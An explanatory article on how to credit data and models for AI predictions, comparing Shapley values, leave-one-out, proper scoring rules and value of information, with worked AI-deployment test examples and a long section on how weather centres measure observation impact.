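# Crediting data and models for their part in AI predictions: Shapley values, influence functions, value of information and scoring-rule markets

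## What it means to credit a contributor to a prediction

Many predictions that people act on depend on contributions from several parties. A hospital's estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease depends on the records of thousands of earlier patients, and a forecast that a new AI system is safe to release depends on the work of whoever tested it. Credit assignment means assigning a number to each contributor's part in such a prediction, usually because someone has to divide a payment or choose which data to collect next. A contributor is anyone who supplies data, a model, a forecast or a measurement that the prediction uses.

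Four methods of assigning credit come from different fields. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Influence functions, from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Value of information, from decision theory, is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. Market scoring rules, from the study of forecasting, pay each participant for the change they make to a shared forecast. These methods measure different things, and much of the confusion in comparing them comes from treating their outputs as estimates of the same quantity.

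### Who contributes, and when

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four roles in a market for AI models. Data contributors supply data, service providers clean or transform it, brokers organise production, and buyers pay for the finished model or its predictions. One company can hold several of these roles. The buyer pays a single price, which the broker has to split, so the broker must decide how much credit each contribution gets.

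Contributions can enter during training or when the model makes a prediction. A patient's record used in training changes the model's parameters, which affects every later prediction. Measuring the record's contribution requires retraining the model without it, or estimating what would happen if someone did. A pressure sensor reading from this morning goes into a model that is already trained, so the operator can measure its contribution by running the model again without it. Zheng and colleagues find the same split in research on Shapley values, where one group of papers attributes predictions to input features and another values training examples. The question "what did the temperature data contribute?" could refer to either kind of contribution, and a weather service with both an archive and a live feed could get two quite different answers.

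Credit for past contributions also differs from the value of data that nobody has collected yet. Dividing last year's revenue requires shares that add up to the total, but a payer budgeting for next year needs to know how much one more dataset would add to the existing data. A new dataset may add nothing, even if existing data of the same kind earned a large share.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, tried to use the credit assigned to existing data to decide which data to collect next. They argue that a training example has no universal value, only a value relative to the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a large British health database, whose data were used to train a model to predict cancer diagnoses. They then trained a second model to predict a patient's value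 from the patient's features and diagnosis, and used it to rank 2,000 candidates for addition to the training set. Adding the highest-ranked candidates first improved the predictions faster than adding candidates at random or by leave-one-out value, a simpler measure defined below. This is encouraging, but the method finds more patients like those who were valuable before, and the ranking doesn't account for the tenth such patient adding less than the first. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) reduces the dependence on one fixed dataset by valuing an example against datasets drawn from a population, but the resulting values add up to the total only on average.

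### Grading the prediction itself

To measure how much a contributor improved a prediction, we first need a way to score the prediction. Forecasters who state probabilities commonly use the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened (Azar, Ban and Mansour, *When should an expert make a prediction?*, 2016). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.9 scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if it happens and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero, which requires giving the actual outcome a probability of 1.

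The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which honest reporting has the highest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every departure from the forecaster's true belief lowers the score they can expect. For a yes-or-no event the check is short. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ but reports $q$ expects

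$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression in $q$ is $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=p$. Exaggeration therefore lowers the expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of −0.611 from reporting 0.7 and −0.765 from reporting 0.9. Under a naive rule that gives a score of $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it does not, the same forecaster does best by reporting 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper rules became an established way of assessing forecasts in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

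The expected log score of an honest forecast is the negative of its Shannon entropy, the standard measure of remaining uncertainty, as *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) sets out. So a piece of information raises the expected log score by exactly as much as it lowers the entropy, which makes the arithmetic below easy.

### From leave-one-out to the Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ contributors, $S$ any group of them, and $v(S)$ the quality of the prediction that $S$ could support alone. Quality might be measured by expected log score, accuracy on a test set, or money. The marginal contribution of contributor $i$ to $S$ is the change in quality when $i$ joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

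The leave-one-out value of contributor $i$ is its marginal contribution to everybody else, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. It is the obvious measure, and it needs only one evaluation per contributor plus one for the full set. But if two contributors supply the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, even though the prediction would be much worse if both were removed.

Payments based on marginal value have the same problem in markets. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which a platform buys data from two users who care about privacy. When the users are alike, each one's data already reveals much about the other, so each has less left to protect and accepts less money. If the users are perfectly correlated, the platform can buy both users' data for a total of a third of a unit, while one user's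 data alone would cost half a unit. As the number of users grows, the pay needed to bring them all in shrinks to zero.

Lloyd Shapley proposed his alternative in 1953. Line the contributors up in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Add them one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over the orders. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley describes the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. With $s$ for the number of contributors in $S$, the formula is

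$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S\not\ni i}s!\,(n-1-s)!\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that doesn't include $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $s!$ orders, and the remaining contributors can follow in $(n-1-s)!$ orders. Dividing by $n!$, the number of possible orders for all $n$ contributors, turns this count into the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Researchers have since used the formula to find mislabelled training examples, select data and design data markets, as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) recounts.

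The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, listed in *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007). Efficiency means that the values add up to the total gain, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry means that two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same value. The null player property means that a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets zero. Additivity means that if $v$ is the sum of two measures, such as the scores on two test questions, a contributor's value is the sum of the values under each.

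How strongly this result supports the Shapley value depends on how much one wants all four properties. Serrano thinks additivity has the least moral content and is mostly a mathematical convenience. He also reports that Peyton Young derived the same formula without additivity, by assuming instead that a contributor with the same marginal contributions in two situations should get the same credit in both. In machine learning, *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) notes that Kwon and Zou consider efficiency unnecessary for valuing data, that Yan and Procaccia see no natural meaning for additivity there, and that people treat symmetry and the null player property as the two basic fairness requirements.

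Those two properties do not rule out leave-one-out, however. It meets all three conditions that Ghorbani and Zou list for an equitable valuation: null player, symmetry and additivity. They reject it for failing those conditions, but a contributor who never adds anything adds nothing to the full set, removing either of two interchangeable contributors changes the score by the same amount, and these changes add up across test questions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes the whole family of rules with these three properties, called semivalues, which differ in how much weight they put on groups of each size. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest group. It lacks efficiency, so the case for choosing Shapley over it rests on the property that Kwon and Zou would give up. Efficiency is hard to do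 without when dividing a fixed sum of money, but it matters much less when the only goal is to rank training examples from best to worst.

### Two identical test reports

For example, a developer might want to forecast whether a new AI system is dangerous, starting from a probability of 0.5 before any testing. Contributors A and B each hold a copy of the same test report. The test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and gives a clean result for 90% of safe ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger to 0.9 and a clean result lowers it to 0.1.

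Without the report, the developer forecasts 0.5 and scores ln 0.5 = −0.693 whatever happens. With it, the forecast gives 0.9 to the truth nine times in ten and 0.1 to the truth one time in ten, so the expected log score is

$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1=-0.095-0.230=-0.325.$$

The report therefore adds −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368 nats, and a second copy adds nothing. If $v$ measures the gain over the untested forecast, then $v(\emptyset)=0$ and $v(\{A\})=v(\{B\})=v(\{A,B\})=0.368$.

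The leave-one-out value of A is $v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})=0.368-0.368=0$, and B's is zero for the same reason. The Shapley value averages each contributor's added value over the two orders in which A and B can join. If A comes first, A adds 0.368 and B adds nothing; if B comes first, the amounts swap. Each contributor's average is (0.368 + 0)/2 = 0.184, and the two averages add up to the report's value of 0.368.

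Zero is a reasonable forecast of the price if A and B compete, while 0.184 is a reasonable way to share out a reward between people who both supplied what the forecast needed. Shapley looked at a similar case, a market in gloves where a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right gloves, competition between the right-glove owners drives the price of a right glove to zero. Yet their Shapley value is about 17 cents each, and the left-glove owner's is about 67 cents. Shapley explained that the right-glove owners still have some bargaining power because they could agree to hold their gloves back. A and B could also agree to withhold their report, and the developer would then lose 0.368 nats. However, a developer who already has A's copy has no reason to pay B anything.

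### What the same report is worth to a decision

So far any gain in certainty has counted as a benefit. A decision maker benefits only if the information changes what they do. The value of information is the difference between two expected payoffs, one for choosing after seeing the information and one for choosing without it. In the notation of *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, lightly simplified,

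$$V=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, $s$ the result of the test, $a$ the action and $u$ the payoff. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea through the statisticians David Blackwell, whose theorem settles when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, and Morris DeGroot, and then to Ronald Howard.

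The definition applies naturally to AI safety testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats safety evaluations as tools for a particular decision maker, and its running example is someone deciding whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the practical value of tests for dangerous capabilities similarly depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions.

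Suppose the developer in the example must either deploy the system or halt it. Deploying a dangerous system incurs a loss of 10, halting a safe one incurs a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes incur no loss. If the system has probability $p$ of being dangerous, the expected loss is $10p$ for deploying and $1-p$ for halting.

| What the developer knows | Probability of danger | Expected cost of deploying | Expected cost of halting | Better action |
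|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | Halt |
| 90% report, alarm | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.10 | Halt |
| 90% report, clean | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Halt |
| 95% report, alarm | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.05 | Halt |
| 95% report, clean | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Deploy |

With no report, the developer halts and has an expected loss of 0.5. With the 90% report, an alarm and a clean result are equally likely, and the developer halts after either one, because even after a clean result the expected loss is 0.9 from halting and 1.0 from deploying. The overall expected loss is still 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The report therefore has no value for this decision, and any division of its value between A and B must sum to zero.

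A 95% report does change the decision. The developer halts after an alarm, with an expected loss of 0.05, and deploys after a clean result, with an expected loss of 0.5. The average is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275, so the report reduces the expected loss by 0.5 − 0.275 = 0.225. Its log-score gain is 0.693 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.495 nats, only about a third more than the 90% report's 0.368.

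The jump occurs because deploying beats halting only when $10p<1-p$, that is, when the probability of danger $p$ is below 1/11. A clean result gets it that low only if the test is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 90.9%. Below that accuracy, the test can still improve the forecast, but it doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss.

Both numbers are valid. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) treats all such measures as reductions in expected loss that differ only in the loss chosen. Log loss leads to Shannon entropy, and squared error leads to variance. Log-score gain is the value of information to someone whose only stake is the log score. Someone with other stakes will value the report differently. If either mistake carries a loss of 1, the 90% report cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1 and is worth 0.4. A developer may also use the same report for other decisions, such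 as how many engineers to put on repairs. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies the effect of adding a separate decision about the same unknown. The extra decision can raise the value of a report and never lowers it.

Whether a second test is worth commissioning also depends on the stakes. Suppose a new 90% test, with errors independent of the first one's, replaces B's copy. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, the second test is useless, because when the tests agree the developer would have followed the first one anyway, and when they disagree the odds return to even, so neither choice is better. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* includes this case as an exercise, with tests that are right 75% of the time. The second test becomes useful if deploying a dangerous system carries a loss of 10 and halting a safe one a loss of 1. The chance that the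 system is safe and both tests come back clean is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, and the chance that it is dangerous and both come back clean is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Deploying after two clean results therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.405 × 1 and adds one of 0.005 × 10, a net reduction of 0.355. After any other pair of results the developer still halts.

So two tests that are each worth nothing alone are worth 0.355 together. Leave-one-out now gives too much credit instead of too little. Removing either test eliminates the whole saving, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0.355, and a payer who used those figures would pay out 0.71, twice the actual saving. The Shapley value of each test is half the saving, about 0.178.

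### Three tests for any method

A method of assigning credit first has to be computable at the scale where someone wants to use it. The exact Shapley formula needs the quality of the prediction for every possible group of contributors, and $n$ contributors form $2^n$ groups. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data of 22 British health centres, for which an exact calculation would mean training about 4.2 million models. For 1,000 individual patients, the number of models has more than 300 digits. Value of information may take very little computing, but somebody has to supply the probability of each test result and the loss from each mistake, and those figures are hard to defend for rare or unprecedented harms.

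The method also has to work when contributors or payers try to game it. A proper scoring rule removes the motive to misreport a probability, but it doesn't stop a contributor from passing off a copy as new data, and the payer still chooses the performance measure on which every value depends. Rescaling the scores can also accidentally weaken the incentive for honesty. Weather forecasters often convert scores into skill scores, which set a reference forecast such as the historical average at 0 and a perfect forecast at 1. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the original rule is proper, though for one common version the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Azar and colleagues note that the guarantee of honesty covers an expert who makes a single prediction, and that the best strategy can include bluffing when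 the expert makes more than one.

Lastly, the method should help a payer choose which data to collect next, and for AI safety this may be the most important of the three. Past credit can be a misleading guide to that choice. In the example of the identical reports, a payer might see the Shapley value of 0.184 and buy a third copy, which would add nothing, or see the leave-one-out values of zero and drop both copies, which would lose 0.368 nats. Log-score gain can also mislead when the payer has a decision to make. A test that certifies 30% of safe systems and never certifies a dangerous one leaves most cases unresolved, and it raises the expected log score by only 0.117 nats, less than a third of what the 90% report adds. But the developer can deploy every certified system without risk, which saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15, while the 90% report saves nothing.

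## How weather centres measure what each observation is worth

Weather services already use estimates of what data is worth to decide on purchases costing hundreds of millions of euros. Forecasting centres take in tens of millions of observations a day. A new satellite can cost billions of pounds. Sarah Dance, a data assimilation researcher at the University of Reading, explains that funders therefore want evidence that it would improve forecasts. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has run workshops on this evidence since 1997, now every four years, and draws on the conclusions to guide the use of existing instruments and the choice of new ones.

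The contributors here are instruments, such as weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ocean buoys and satellites. A procedure called data assimilation combines their readings with a recent forecast, called the background, to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This estimate is called the analysis. If the background puts the temperature over a stretch of ocean at 10 degrees and a buoy reports 12, the analysis will lie between the two, closer to whichever has the smaller expected error. The forecasting model then starts from the analysis and calculates the weather for the days ahead.

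### Withholding one kind of data

The most direct way to value a kind of observation is an observing system experiment. A centre withholds the data, repeats weeks or months of assimilation and forecasting, and compares the errors with those of a control run that used all the data. The result is a leave-one-out value for a whole class of instruments. The rerun has to be long because each background comes from an earlier analysis, so the effects of missing data carry over between cycles.

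Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of observing system experiments*, tested two models at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from physical equations. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in daily use since February 2025, is a neural network trained on records of past weather. AIFS has no assimilation procedure and starts from the analyses that IFS produces, so both models started from the same analyses in each experiment.

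The team ran five set-ups. The control used the full set of observations, and each of the others left out one type:

- conventional observations, which means readings taken on the spot by weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys
- microwave radiances, which are satellite measurements of the microwave radiation coming from the atmosphere and the surface
- infrared radiances
- radio occultation, which measures how much signals from navigation satellites bend on their way through the atmosphere.

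Each set-up covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023, with a ten-day forecast every 12 hours. To reduce computation, the team ran IFS on a grid of about 27 km instead of the 9 km used in daily forecasting.

In both models, losing conventional observations did the most damage in the Northern Hemisphere, where conventional instruments have the best coverage. Losing microwave radiances, generally the most valuable satellite data, did the most damage in the Southern Hemisphere. Infrared radiances and radio occultation had smaller but statistically significant benefits, particularly in the south. In AIFS, conventional observations also ranked first in the tropics.

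Losing conventional, microwave or infrared data usually reduced the accuracy of AIFS more than that of IFS. For tropical winds at an altitude of about 12 km, five days ahead, the percentage increase in error was at least twice as large for AIFS as for IFS. Still, even the most damaging losses only made a five-day AIFS forecast about as accurate as a forecast for six hours later would normally be. With all the data, AIFS's errors were mostly 10 to 25% smaller than those of IFS in the middle and upper troposphere (the troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere), so AIFS remained more accurate overall.

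Bormann and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger losses. The first is that AIFS adds less error as the forecast runs, so errors in the starting point make up more of the total. This is consistent with the extra losses being largest in the tropics, where AIFS has its biggest advantage over IFS. The second is that AIFS works best on analyses that resemble those it was trained on, and withholding data makes the analyses less like them. Without conventional observations, average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and average temperatures in parts of the tropics changed by more than 0.4 degrees. The other three omissions typically changed temperatures in the troposphere by less than 0.2 degrees.

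The researchers think the change in the analyses' character may matter more, but it can't fully explain the losses in AIFS. Those losses were clearly larger in June to August, while the shifts in the analyses appeared in both seasons. The researchers propose fine-tuning AIFS on analyses made without the missing data to see how much accuracy returns. This untested question is important for credit assignment because an operator who lost a data source for good would retrain the model, so the AIFS figures probably overstate the data's long-term value.

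An earlier upgrade to ECMWF's IFS made its analyses more accurate, but AIFS produced significantly worse forecasts from them until ECMWF fine-tuned it on the new analyses. A payment scheme based on the immediate change in AIFS's accuracy would have penalised the people who improved the analyses.

Radio occultation didn't follow the general pattern. Its effect in the troposphere was about the same in both models, but in the lower stratosphere, the layer above, its effect on tropical forecasts was very large in IFS and much smaller in AIFS. Bormann and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of AIFS, which has only one level above 100 hPa (roughly 16 km) and gives high altitudes little weight in training. The value of the same measurements therefore depends heavily on which model uses them.

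Five set-ups are also too few to calculate exact Shapley values. The calculation for four types of data would require all 16 combinations, each with six months of assimilation.

### Tracing an error back to each observation

Nobody could afford to repeat such an experiment for every buoy and satellite channel. Many centres therefore also compute the forecast sensitivity-based observation impact, or FSOI, which divides a change in forecast error among all the observations behind one analysis. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, start from a measure of forecast error,

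$$e(x)=\big(\mathcal{M}(x)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)^{T}\,C\,\big(\mathcal{M}(x)-x^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the starting state, $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's forecast from it, and $x^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference for what the weather turned out to be. The matrix $C$ sets how much each variable and region counts. If $x_b$ is the background and $x_a$ the analysis, the observations changed the error by approximately

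$$e(x_a)-e(x_b)\approx(x_a-x_b)^{T}\Big[M_b^{T}C\big(\mathcal{M}(x_b)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)+M_a^{T}C\big(\mathcal{M}(x_a)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

The terms in round brackets inside the square brackets are the errors of the two forecasts, from the background and from the analysis. $M_b^{T}$ and $M_a^{T}$ are the adjoints of the model, built from its derivatives, and carry those errors back to the starting state. The part in square brackets, $g$, therefore shows which changes to the starting state would have raised or lowered the error.

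To get from the starting state to single observations, we need the rule that assimilation uses, $x_a-x_b=K(y-\mathcal{H}x_b)$. Here $y$ is the list of readings, $\mathcal{H}x_b$ is the list of readings the instruments would have given if the background had been right, and $K$ holds the weights. With $d=y-\mathcal{H}x_b$ for the differences, the change in error becomes

$$\sum_i d_i\,(K^{T}g)_i,$$

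and the $i$-th term is the FSOI of observation $i$. A negative value means that the observation reduced the error.

For example, suppose a model forecasts a single temperature and assumes it won't change. The background is 10 degrees and the outcome is 12. A buoy's reading raises the analysis by 2 degrees and a satellite's reading lowers it by 0.5, so the analysis is 11.5 and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.25. $g$ is (10 − 12) + (11.5 − 12) = −2.5. The buoy's FSOI is 2 × (−2.5) = −5 and the satellite's is −0.5 × (−2.5) = +1.25, which add up to the actual change in squared error, −3.75.

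These are also the Shapley values. Adding the buoy first changes the squared error from 4 to 0, and adding it after the satellite changes the error from 6.25 to 0.25, so its average effect is (−4 − 6)/2 = −5. The same calculation gives +1.25 for the satellite. The match is exact when the model is linear, the error is quadratic and each reading moves the analysis by the same amount whether or not the others are included. Under those conditions, a centre can get Shapley values for millions of observations from two forecasts and two backward runs of the model, without testing any combinations of observations.

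The last condition fails in practice. When a satellite stops transmitting, assimilation gives the remaining observations more weight, which recovers part of the lost accuracy. Two satellites that duplicate each other can therefore both have good FSOI values even though losing either would do little harm. An observing system experiment includes this adjustment, and Varley (2023), in *The social and economic benefits of EPS-Aeolus and EPS-Sterna*, calls it the more conservative measure. Varley reports both measures for Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds by laser until 2023. FSOI gave it 4.59% of the error reduction due to all observations, making it the third most valuable instrument in space. In the observing system experiment, withholding its data raised mid-latitude forecast errors by around 1% for up to six days ahead. This 1% is a change in the forecast error itself, so it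 can't be compared directly with the 4.59%.

The methods agreed in a recent case at ECMWF. In *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data*, Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues (2026) withheld the pressure readings of all drifting ocean buoys from December 2025 to February 2026, and forecasts clearly got worse on average. FSOI also showed a benefit from the buoys, largest along the mid-latitude storm tracks, where the background is uncertain and other observations are scarce.

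For the same winter they withheld observations from field campaigns, in which researchers make extra measurements for a limited time. These included data from dropsondes (instruments that aircraft release to measure the air as they fall), balloons from one university site and newly deployed buoys. This time, withholding the data had no clear effect on average scores, apart from a minor loss of accuracy at short range in the Northern Hemisphere. But a three-month average could easily hide a large improvement in the forecast of one storm, and a better flood warning might repay the cost of the flights. Lindskog and colleagues have not yet studied individual storms.

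### Models that learn directly from observations

AIFS is trained on analyses, but ECMWF is also developing models that learn from raw observations and predict future ones, without a physical model or a separate assimilation step. Laloyaux and colleagues computed FSOI for one of these, GraphDOP, using a version trained on a selection of instruments from 2013 to 2021. The adjoint of a physical model is a major piece of software, whereas standard machine-learning tools calculate a neural network's derivatives automatically, and the whole diagnosis ran on a single graphics processor. The formula also doesn't need the weights $K$, because GraphDOP's inputs are the readings themselves. Here $x_a$ is the actual readings and $x_b$ is the previous forecast's predictions of them.

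Over January and February 2023, most types of data reduced the error of GraphDOP's 12-hour forecasts. Two channels of ATMS, a satellite microwave instrument, reduced it by a particularly large amount. One is sensitive to the surface and the other to humidity. Two other ATMS channels increased the error, perhaps because they mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere that the model has trouble separating. Surface pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans had more effect than those from Europe and the United States, which have many more stations.

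These results depend on what counts as error. The global measure gave every observation equal weight, so the most numerous types of data dominated it. The team also calculated error using only temperatures about 1.5 km up, as measured by balloons around the Antarctic coast. For a one-day forecast, the balloons' temperature readings at that height accounted for about 3% of the change in error and one infrared satellite channel for about 2%. For a four-day forecast, the balloons' share fell to 0.5% and the infrared channel's rose to 3%.

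A flaw in the model can also make accurate observations look harmful. GraphDOP was a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada. Readings colder than the model predicted reinforced this bias and were more likely to get a bad FSOI value, while warmer readings offset it and tended to get a good one. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest using FSOI to choose training data and filter out bad readings, which nobody has yet tried with GraphDOP. If the model is biased, this filter could discard good data.

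Withholding observations had much larger effects on this family of models than on AIFS. McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone*, took a model trained on the full set of observations and left some types out of its inputs for June to August 2022. Forecasts deteriorated far more than in IFS, up to a hundred times as much according to Bormann and colleagues, and losing microwave data had an especially large effect. The researchers suspect that the model relies too heavily on microwave data, and that training it with some observations missing would help. They also warn that these were first experiments. The model had no radio occultation data and much less infrared data than IFS, so it depended more on the other observations.

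FSOI has a more basic limitation for models that learn from data, because it divides credit only among the observations in today's input. An instrument that stopped working years ago therefore has an FSOI of zero. Yet McNally and colleagues found that data from such an instrument can still be useful. They trained the model with and without readings from a microwave sounder on Metop-A, a European weather satellite. The version trained with them made better forecasts over a period when the sounder was no longer supplying data.

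Only retraining revealed this benefit. Derivatives with respect to the training data, covered in a later section, could in principle estimate it without retraining. Dance considers it unclear how to measure what a particular kind of observation adds to the training of a weather model. AIFS has the same problem because it learned from analyses that combine decades of observations, and FSOI for a current forecast gives those observations no credit.

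It also makes the field campaigns harder to judge. In *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues plan to add campaign measurements to the training data, hoping the model will learn about processes that routine instruments capture poorly. If it does, measurements with no visible effect on this winter's average forecasts might improve later forecasts everywhere. But a campaign covers a small area for a short time, and it is not yet known whether the model can generalise from so little data.

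### Instruments that nobody has built

Withholding experiments and FSOI both need real readings, so meteorologists can't use them to value an instrument that hasn't been built. Instead, they run observing system simulation experiments, in which they treat a detailed computer simulation of the atmosphere as the true weather. They calculate what existing and proposed instruments would have measured in it, add realistic errors, and feed the results into assimilation. They then compare forecasts made with and without the proposed instrument against the simulated weather, which they know exactly.

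Rivoire, Marty and colleagues did this for a set of small satellites proposed by EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, in *A global observing‐system simulation experiment for the EPS–Sterna microwave constellation*. ECMWF's *Evaluation of initial future EPS-Sterna constellations with 50 and 183 GHz* uses a related method for the same satellites. The method runs several assimilations in parallel, each with slightly different inputs, and treats the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. If simulated satellites narrow the spread by 4%, experience suggests that the error of a 24-hour forecast would fall by about as much.

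According to Varley, ECMWF's method predicted that EPS-Sterna would cut the error in a standard measure of mid-level pressure by 4.28% in the Northern Hemisphere, 12 hours ahead, and by about 7% in the Arctic. The French weather service's simulation gave lower figures for the northern mid-latitudes, presumably because its forecasting system used fewer of the microwave readings. Since the results depend on each simulation's assumptions, agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than a precise figure from one.

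Both studies added the new satellites to a realistic set of existing ones, which is essential because each additional instrument contributes less. Varley cites experiments that withheld data from seven microwave sounders already in orbit. The first three sounders reduced errors in one- and two-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere by about 4%, and the other four together by only another 2%. A buyer who multiplied the average past contribution of a sounder by the number of new ones would overestimate what the new ones would add.

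Varley, writing on behalf of EUMETSAT, used the forecast improvements to make a business case. Weather services bring EUMETSAT's member states an estimated 52.8 billion euros of benefits a year. Varley credits EPS-Sterna with reducing forecast error by 6% over those states, and a planned successor to Aeolus with reducing it by 3% over the Northern Hemisphere.

| Programme | Lifetime cost (million euros) | Lifetime benefit (million euros) | Benefit per euro of cost |
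|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-Sterna | 641 | 32,700 | 51 |
| EPS-Aeolus | 688 | 13,600 | 20 |

The benefits look roughly proportional to the error reductions. Six per cent of 52.8 billion is about 3.2 billion a year, which, added up over EPS-Sterna's lifetime with later years discounted, comes close to its total benefit. Assuming this proportionality is the weakest step in the argument, because a better forecast doesn't always change a decision, and there is no reason why the latest 6% should be worth as much as an average 6%. Varley admits that the benefits may be overestimated if people don't act on better forecasts, but thinks that leaving out the value of lives saved more than offsets this. The weakness hardly matters for this purchase, because even if the benefits were overestimated tenfold, they would still be five times EPS-Sterna's cost.

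EUMETSAT's council unanimously approved EPS-Sterna in January 2026. The agency's *Europe backs transformative polar satellite constellation* (2025), updated after the vote, cites the impact studies and the benefit-cost ratio of up to 51. It also says that data from a prototype in orbit since August 2024 has confirmed the projected improvements. The programme will launch 20 satellites, the first six in 2029.

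U.S. law requires this kind of study. Under the U.S. Code section *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) must run simulation experiments before it acquires a major observing system with a lifetime cost above 500 million dollars. The same threshold applies to data from private companies. The 2017 act that set this rule also ordered a study of radio occultation within 30 days.

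### Paying private suppliers for their impact

NOAA now buys radio occultation data from two companies, PlanetiQ and Spire. The data come as profiles, each a set of readings through the depth of the atmosphere. IROWG (2025), the international working group of radio occultation specialists, ranks the technique among the top two or three observing systems by effect on forecasts. It recommends buying more data because trials with up to 35,000 profiles a day showed significant further improvement.

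The contracts do not pay for that improvement directly. NOAA agreed to pay 35.5 million dollars for 10,000 profiles a day for the year from September 2025, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA CDP Announces RODB-2 IDIQ Delivery Order-5 contract awards* (2025). That is just under 10 dollars a profile, and the price also covers some measurements of the upper atmosphere. Because the price is fixed, a supplier whose profiles turn out to be twice as useful earns nothing extra that year.

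NOAA uses measured impact earlier, when it decides whether to buy. In June 2026 it awarded about 10 million dollars to two companies for microwave data, partly to test how the data affects its forecasts. NOAA (2026) intends to make sustained purchases if the tests succeed. A company therefore has a reason to do well in the tests, but afterwards NOAA pays it for delivering what the contract specifies.

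Gaming seems to be rare in this field, probably mainly because suppliers don't earn more when their FSOI improves. Most of the instruments belong to public agencies, and the private suppliers work for a fixed price. The forecasting centres also run the evaluations and can check each reading against the background and against neighbouring instruments.

Paying by FSOI would give suppliers a reason to game it. Suppose two companies measure the same quantity, their readings agree, and both readings have the same expected error as the background. Assimilation then gives the background and each reading a weight of one third, and the companies split the credit equally. If one company submits its reading twice, as two independent measurements, all four weights become one quarter and its share of the credit rises from a half to two thirds. A supplier who knew that the model was too cold could also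 shift its readings slightly upwards and earn more for less accurate data. In GraphDOP, observations near the end of the 12-hour input window had the largest effect, so suppliers might crowd their measurements into those hours.

Paying suppliers by how much the forecast worsens when their data is withheld would remove the reward for an exact copy, since withholding the copy would barely change the forecast. But, like any leave-one-out payment, it would underpay two competing suppliers whose data overlaps. A small supplier's result would also be noisy. If withholding three months of campaign data produced no clear change in average scores, one company's payment could depend largely on chance.

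The buyer would also have a lot of control over the measured impact, because it chooses the forecasting model, the region, the variable and the number of days ahead. In the Antarctic example, measuring impact four days ahead instead of one cut the balloons' share from 3% to 0.5%. A company selling radio occultation data could lose much of its income when a weather centre switched from IFS to AIFS, even if its measurements were as accurate as before.

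## Computing Shapley values for training data, from small classifiers to a language model

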